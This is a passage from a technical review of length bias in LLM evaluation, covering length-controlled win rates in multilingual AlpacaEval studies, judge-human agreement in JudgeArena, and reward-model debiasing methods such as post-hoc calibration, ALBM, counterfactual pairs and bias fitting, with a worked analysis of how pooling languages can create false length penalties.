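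Several research groups have translated AlpacaEval's 805 instructions into other languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, give both kinds of win rate side by side, which makes the size of the correction visible. They compared three ways of training a model on preferences:

- SFT+DPO uses ordinary preference pairs in English and the target language.
- CLO teaches the model to prefer an answer in the target language to one in English.
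- CRPO, their own method, ranks good and bad answers in both languages together.

GPT-5 judged each trained model's responses against those of a version given only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

| Language | SFT+DPO, raw | SFT+DPO, controlled | CLO, raw | CLO, controlled | CRPO, raw | CRPO, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 | 60.2 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
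| Indonesian | 60.4 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 68.0 |
| Korean | 66.0 | 65.0 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| Swahili | 47.0 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| Bengali | 36.9 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 55.7 | 53.9 |

The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Across all three models, length control changed win rates by at most about 2.5 points, whereas it changed some win rates on the English leaderboard by more than 14. One likely reason is that both answers came from versions of the same model, which probably wrote answers of similar length.

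Length control reversed the order of two methods in only one of the 15 combinations of model and language. For Llama 3 in Bengali, SFT+DPO led CLO by 3.6 points before length control and trailed it by 0.9 afterwards. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the length-controlled result is close to a tie.

The average absolute correction ranged from 0.3 points in Chinese to 1.4 in Bengali. The judge may respond more to length in Bengali, or training may have changed the length of the Bengali answers more. Average answer lengths for each model and language, along with the fitted values of φ, would distinguish between these explanations.

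### Multilingual studies without length control

Other studies report only raw win rates. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested models in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 15.6% in English, almost the same as its raw win rate of 15.8% on the original leaderboard. Length control nearly doubled that leaderboard figure.

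Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer translations of its English answers over its own answers in other languages. After two rounds, Llama's win rate averaged 22.2% across the five languages, compared with 16.4% for the older GPT-4. If length control raised GPT-4's score in the other languages as much as it did in English, GPT-4 could have the higher average. The training may also have lengthened Llama's answers, because models often write more in English. But much of the improvement in Russian, from 7.8% to 19.3%, could come from Llama answering in Russian more often.

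In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used raw win rates to compare reward models. They trained some reward models on English preferences and others on translated ones, then used each to tune Qwen2.5-7B in Spanish, Italian, Korean or Chinese. Reward models trained on English worked at least as well as those trained on the target language and raised the win rate in Spanish by 9.3 points.

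A reward model that favours long answers can teach a chatbot to write more, as Singhal and colleagues found in English. If the judge also favours long answers, the raw win rate rises even when the answers are no better. Hong and colleagues' conclusion may well be right, but length-controlled win rates would show how much of the 9.3 points came from length. Calculating them for both studies would require only the existing answers and verdicts.

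Length control does not correct for differences in the baseline's quality between languages, so win rates are still hard to compare across them. In Yang and colleagues' results, Aya-23-8B scored 15.3% in English and 18.5% in German. The higher German score could reflect better answers from Aya-23-8B, worse answers from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, or both.

### Human votes by language

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the human evidence that *CROCO* lacks. JudgeArena is software that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, m-ArenaHard and other benchmarks with any judge. Its standard judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The software multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by 0.3 and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function, so a lead of two points gives 65% and a lead of nine points gives 94%.

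The procedure does not adjust for length. The original AlpacaEval does, and version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has an adjustment called style control, which covers both length and markdown formatting. A result from JudgeArena is therefore not comparable with a published score from either benchmark. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include features other than length by giving each its own term.

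To find out where judges can be trusted, Lushtaku and colleagues compared their choices with votes from Chatbot Arena and from compar:IA, a French government website of the same kind. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Three judges were tested in every language with at least 100 votes, using up to 200 votes per language. In three languages, the uncertainty range included zero, so the judges may have done no better than chance. JudgeArena excludes those languages by default and supports 33 others.

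Agreement is low even in English, where the best judges in a separate test reached a kappa of 0.17. If chance agreement were 50%, they would agree with the voter 58.5% of the time. The task is hard for people too, since the researchers' own choices on 200 English and French prompts had a kappa of only 0.2 with the original votes.

These results show whether a judge does better than chance in a language, but not whether length affects its choices, since the voters may share any length preference it has. The human votes could help test length control, but the researchers would first have to add length control to their scoring.

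A few extremely long answers can distort length control by inflating the standard deviation s so much that ordinary differences in length appear close to zero. In JudgeArena's tests, EuroLLM-1.7B reached its output limit in 24% of its answers, and many answers that reached the limit were degenerate. Removing extremely long answers or capping their length before the regression would avoid this problem.

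### What validation in a language requires

*CROCO* controls for length and *JudgeArena* includes human votes, but neither combines length control with human evaluation. Lee and colleagues cite the English paper to support the claim that length-controlled win rates are robust to verbosity. None of this establishes that these win rates work in Korean or Bengali. A proper validation would combine human preferences, answers matched for quality, and deliberate changes in length.

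Researchers could validate length control in a language by having native speakers vote on answers from many models, then checking whether length control brings the judge's ranking closer to the speakers' ranking. This needs a large sample, because even with 38 models, the English improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Two hundred pairwise votes spread over 20 models would give each model only 20 comparisons, too few for a reliable ranking.

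Researchers should also fit the regression to the human votes. If the human and judge length coefficients are the same, length affects the judge's verdicts no more than it affects people's votes, and removing the effect may make the ranking less useful to people. If the judge's coefficient is much larger, the case for correcting it is stronger. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the human coefficient is about ±0.45 with 200 votes and about ±0.14 with 2,000.

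Pairs of answers with equal quality but different lengths would test whether the length coefficient reflects the judge's bias toward length or the better quality of longer answers. Suppose the regression gives φ = 1 on ordinary answers. If this is all bias, the judge should prefer the longer answer in 68% of equal-quality pairs that differ in length by one standard deviation. If longer answers had won only because they were better, it should prefer them in 50%. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about five points, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases.

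The matched translations in *Penalizing Length* show that professionals can build such a set in ten languages. A chat benchmark would need larger differences in length, since most of those translations differ by fewer than 20 tokens. It would also need native speakers to confirm that the longer answer contains no useful additions, because an automatic rewrite may include some even when the instructions don't call for them.

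To test whether rankings stay stable when answers change length, researchers would repeat the English test in the target language, asking each model for concise and detailed answers. They should measure how much the length changed, because a weak model may ignore the request in some languages, and its score would then be stable whether or not the correction works. They should also have speakers of the language check the content, because a concise answer that leaves out an important step should not be expected to keep its score.

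The same experiment could include truncated answers and answers in the wrong language, the two cases where the correction is most likely to fail. Running it with at least two judges, and measuring length in both characters and tokens, would show how much the ranking depends on the judge and the unit of length.

French would be a practical place to start because the compar:IA website already collects French votes, and its data contain a much larger share of French than Chatbot Arena's. Languages such as Swahili and Bengali would need new votes, and success in French would not show that the correction works for them.

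## Removing length bias from reward scores

Length-controlled win rates correct comparisons between whole models, but developers who use a reward model to filter answers or train a chatbot need to correct the reward of each answer. They can adjust the rewards after scoring, retrain the reward model or edit its internal calculation. All three approaches have reduced length bias in English tests, but a single correction fitted to several languages could create a length bias in a language that had none.

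### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Post-hoc reward calibration adjusts rewards without retraining the model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward has two parts:

reward = true reward + bias(length)

One method measures length in characters and assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. Under this assumption, any difference in average reward between lengths is bias, so subtracting the average reward at an answer's length from its score leaves the true reward, apart from a constant.

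Suppose answers of about 500 characters have an average reward of 1.0 and answers of about 1,500 characters have an average of 2.5.

| Answer | Characters | Reward | Average at that length | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Q | 1,500 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

Q has the higher reward, but it scores below average for its length, so P wins after calibration.

The simplest version averages the rewards of all answers within a fixed distance in length. A narrow window may contain too few answers for a reliable average, while a wide one mixes answers with different amounts of bias. Huang and colleagues therefore refine the estimate with locally weighted regression:

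1. For each answer, select a fixed share of the data, made up of the answers closest to it in length.
2. Weight each selected answer by (1 − (distance / largest distance)³)³. An answer halfway to the edge of the selection has a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge has a weight of zero.
3. Fit a straight line to the selected rewards, using these weights, and read off its value at the answer's length.
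4. Reduce the weights of answers whose rewards are far from the fitted values, and fit the line again. The researchers repeat this step three times.
5. Subtract the final value from the answer's reward.

The method needs no human labels, and calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor. But it can't distinguish bias from quality, so if longer answers are better in a particular dataset, it also subtracts points they deserve. Developers who expect this can multiply the correction by a constant below 1.

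### Three tests of calibration

Huang and colleagues first calibrated 33 reward models on RewardBench. Locally weighted regression raised accuracy by 2.93 percentage points on average, and by 3.11 when the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty per character beforehand. The penalty alone and the simple average each raised it by a little over two points. Regression lowered the accuracy of five models, by about one point at most.

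The composition of RewardBench probably contributes to these gains. The shorter answer is the better one in 60% of its pairs, so a preference for long answers lowers accuracy there more than usual. Multiplying the correction by 1.4, which makes the models favour short answers, increased the average gain to 3.14 points. The same correction could lower accuracy on a benchmark where the better answer is usually longer.

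In the second test, eight reward models ranked 184 chatbots by their AlpacaEval answers. The table gives the rank correlation between these rankings and three versions of the Chatbot Arena ranking, averaged over the eight models.

| Chatbot Arena ranking | Original rewards | Length-controlled regression | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| August 2024, more chatbots | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
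| August 2024, votes adjusted for length | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Calibration worked about as well as AlpacaEval's own length control, and it can be used without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. However, it hardly improved agreement with the unadjusted August votes, and it reduced agreement for two of the eight reward models. The larger gain in the last row is weaker evidence of better judgment, because both rankings in that comparison were adjusted for length.

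The third test used calibrated rewards to train chatbots. For each of about 60,000 instructions, two models each wrote five answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers then trained the chatbots on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in percent, with the mean answer length in characters in brackets.

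| Chatbot and reward model | Original rewards | Fixed length penalty | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 (2,404) | 50.0 (1,989) | 51.4 (1,867) |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0 (2,438) | 48.4 (1,996) | 50.5 (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 (2,365) | 67.5 (1,491) | 69.5 (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 (2,106) | 66.3 (1,426) | 70.5 (1,780) |

Calibration raised the win rate by seven to ten points, but the fixed penalty achieved most of that gain in three of the four cases. The penalty is less reliable elsewhere because reward models use different scales. In the ranking test, subtracting 0.001 points per character had no effect on one reward model and made another's ranking much worse.

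### Separate rewards for length and quality

Some questions need a longer answer than others, so a correction that treats all prompts alike can remove a justified preference for detail. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), which trains a reward model with three outputs:

reward = quality reward + prompt weight × length reward

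Training pushes the length reward to correlate with token count and the quality reward to be uncorrelated with it. The prompt weight depends only on the question. For example, a request for a detailed explanation could have a weight of 0.8, and a request for a date a weight near zero.

The researchers trained a model on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open questions, and compared ALBM with two other corrections. Singhal and colleagues' method balances the training data by length. ODIN, like ALBM, learns separate quality and length rewards, but it then discards the length reward.

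| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Errors when people preferred the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

All three corrections removed most of the correlation, but only ALBM did so without losing accuracy. Its one-point gain over ordinary training did not hold on other base models. ALBM was less accurate than ordinary training by 1.2 points on Llama 3 8B and 0.3 points on a larger Vicuna model, though still more accurate than the other two corrections.

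Bu and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM chatbot in 37% of comparisons and the ordinarily trained one in 28%, and the rest were ties. The ALBM chatbot's answers were 13% shorter, so a preference for longer answers would not explain why GPT-4o chose it more often.

ALBM brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero on WebGPT, but only partly reduced it on new datasets. With ALBM, the correlation was 0.20 on technical forum answers and 0.32 on chatbot conversations, compared with 0.36 and 0.66 with ordinary training.

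### Pairs that change only length or only content

Ordinary preference data rarely show whether an answer won because of its length or its content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create counterfactual pairs, which show how a comparison would have turned out if only an answer's length or only its content had been different.

Suppose the preference data favour a 300-token answer, A, over a 100-token answer, B. GPT-4o mini condenses A to the length of B while trying to keep its meaning. If a reward model prefers A to B but B to the condensed A, the researchers attribute the original preference to length. They then add a training pair in which B beats the condensed A. They also add pairs in which A beats an equally long version with worse content, such as one missing important details.

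Kim and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the changes in length reversed the reward model's choice, which was true of 47% of the pairs. The procedure produced about 412,000 training pairs.

Training a chatbot with the corrected reward model instead of the original raised its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B from 19.0% to 37.2%. The raw win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%, while the average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Most of the length-controlled gain therefore depends on how much the metric raises scores for shorter answers.

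The reward model itself remained weak. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, about the 50% expected from guessing. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. These results suggest that training removed a strong preference for length, but not that the model learned to recognise good content.

The new labels may also be wrong, because no person compared B with the condensed A, and condensing an answer can remove what made it better. The researchers used an automatic classifier to check that the meaning had stayed the same, but it could miss small losses of meaning.

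### Fitting the shape of the bias

A fixed penalty assumes that every extra token adds the same amount to the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* instead estimates how reward varies with length, then removes that relationship. The researchers first train an ordinary, length-biased reward model, then train a small network to predict its rewards from token count alone. Finally, they retrain the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the network's predictions. In this stage, they alternate between training the two models every eight steps so that the network can adjust as the bias changes.

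The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty large enough for short answers would therefore penalise long ones too heavily.

The table shows accuracy on chatbot conversations for reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Test pairs | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, bias fitting | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, bias fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
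| People preferred the longer answer | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Bias fitting made accuracy more even without changing overall accuracy much. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. DPO training gave smaller gains, of about two to four points.

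A curve fitted to English answers, with its bend at 100 tokens, could correct answers in other languages by the wrong amount. Qwen3's tokenizer has a token premium of 4.56 for Hindi, so a 60-token English answer takes about 274 tokens in Hindi. The English version would fall on the steep part of the curve and the Hindi version on the flat part, but it is unknown whether a reward model's bias bends at the same token count in Hindi.

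### A probe that raised the correlation

Fein and colleagues remove length bias inside the reward model. Before it calculates a reward, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged the vectors of verbose and concise correct answers to school mathematics problems and took the difference between the two averages. This difference, scaled to length 1, is the probe p. For a new text with vector h, they remove the part that points in the probe's direction:

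corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The model then calculates the reward from the corrected vector as usual. The table shows how the correction affects the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, and accuracy in the mathematics test when the correct answer was verbose.

| Reward model | Correlation, before → after | Accuracy with verbose correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 83.7% → 46.6% |
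| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The probe nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues don't regard the increase as a failure, because the AllenAI model had penalised verbose answers in the mathematics test and the probe removed much of that penalty, which also raised rewards for long answers on RewardBench 2.

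That reading fits the mathematics results, but it doesn't show that the higher rewards were deserved on RewardBench 2, where the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The drop is within the five-point loss that the researchers had set as acceptable.

### Why corrections fail on new data

A correction learned from one dataset works on another only if length has a similar effect on the rewards in both. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.002 points per word in mathematics answers but adds 0.001 per word in chat answers. A correction fitted to the mathematics answers adds 0.002 points per word to every answer. This removes the bias in mathematics but triples it in chat, from 0.001 to 0.003 points per word.

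A correction based on answers to many prompts can also count differences between the prompts as length bias. It will then penalise the longer of two answers to the same question, even if the reward model had not favoured it.

Fein and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration on new AlpacaEval prompts. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward score and answer length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, this within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so calibration replaced a weak preference for long answers with a stronger one for short answers.

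The harm from calibration was clearer on mathematics problems, where the share of correct answers among the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues were comparing calibration with their own method, but there is little room to favour one method when judging whether a mathematics answer is correct.

### Calibrating two languages together

Pooling languages could cause the same failure as pooling prompts. None of the five papers reports separate results for any language other than English. Four used English benchmarks and preference data. The fifth, by Kim and colleagues, also used Chatbot Arena votes, some of which come from conversations in other languages. The multilingual problems and remedies below are therefore inferences from how the methods work.

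Suppose the same content takes 100 tokens in language A and 250 in language B. The reward model has no length bias in either language, but it scores B 0.5 points higher for another reason, such as greater leniency. If nearly all the variation in length lies between the languages, a straight line through the pooled data has a slope of

0.5 / (250 − 100) = 0.0033 points per token

Calibration subtracts this line. All the answers below are equally good.

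| Answer | Tokens | Original reward | Value subtracted | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A, longer | 200 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| B, typical | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B, longer | 350 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.33 |

The correction introduces a length penalty in language A, which is easy to miss because the typical answers now have equal rewards. In that language, a 200-token answer now scores 0.33 points below a 100-token one, although the model had scored them equally before. If the longer answer deserved a 0.2-point lead because it included an extra step, it would now lose by 0.13.

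Locally weighted regression might not help. With equal numbers of answers in A and B, the third of the data closest to 200 tokens would be almost all B answers. The method would then subtract about 0.5 points from the 200-token A answer, more than the straight line does.

Real answers vary more in length within a language, which weakens the effect. If answer lengths in both A and B had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the pooled slope would fall to 0.0012. The longer A answer would still lose 0.12 points, and this false penalty would be larger for languages with a bigger gap in rewards.

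The direction of the error depends on which language has the higher rewards. If the reward model scored B 0.5 points lower than A, the slope would be negative and calibration would favour longer answers in both languages.

### The data each remedy needs

Developers could avoid the false slope in several ways.

| Remedy | Data needed | New preference labels | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate within each language | Several hundred scored answers per language, with varied lengths | No | No |
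| Pool the languages and add a constant for each | Scored answers in every language, but fewer of each | No | No |
| Train on length-balanced pairs | Enough preference pairs in each language to discard some | Usually | Yes |
| Train on counterfactual pairs | Rewritten answers in each language, checked for changes in meaning | Possibly | Yes |

Calibrating within each language is the simplest remedy. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred answers were enough in English, but the number needed in other languages depends on how much answer lengths vary. For a rough estimate, suppose rewards have a standard deviation of one point for reasons other than length. With 200 answers whose lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the estimated effect of a 100-token difference has a margin of error of about ±0.14 points. If the standard deviation of the lengths is only 20 tokens, the margin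 is about ±0.7 points, which is larger than the false penalty in the example. Developers could increase the variation in length by asking a model for both concise and detailed answers.

Subtracting the full average score at each length also removes the average difference between languages, much as a language offset does. This is a mistake if the answers really are worse in one language. Developers could instead subtract only the part of that average that changes with length, which keeps the difference between languages.

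Adding a constant for each language to the pooled regression separates the gap between languages from β, the effect of each extra token. In the example, the constants account for the 0.5-point gap and β is zero. As with length-controlled win rates, a single β for all languages works only if length has the same effect in each. Estimating β separately for each language would need about as much data as separate calibration.

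Length-balanced training requires the most preference data, and Bu and colleagues' results show that it can reduce accuracy even in English. Developers should balance the pairs separately in each language, because the combined data could look balanced even if longer answers won too often in Hindi and too rarely in German. Balancing also doesn't remove constant score differences between languages.

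Developers could build counterfactual pairs from existing preferences, but they would need a model that can reliably shorten and lengthen text in the target language. They would also need separate length groups for each language. If they sorted English and Hindi answers into the same five groups by token count, an ordinary Hindi answer could count as "very long". Native speakers would need to check a sample of the rewrites, since automatic checks of meaning may be less accurate in languages with little training data.
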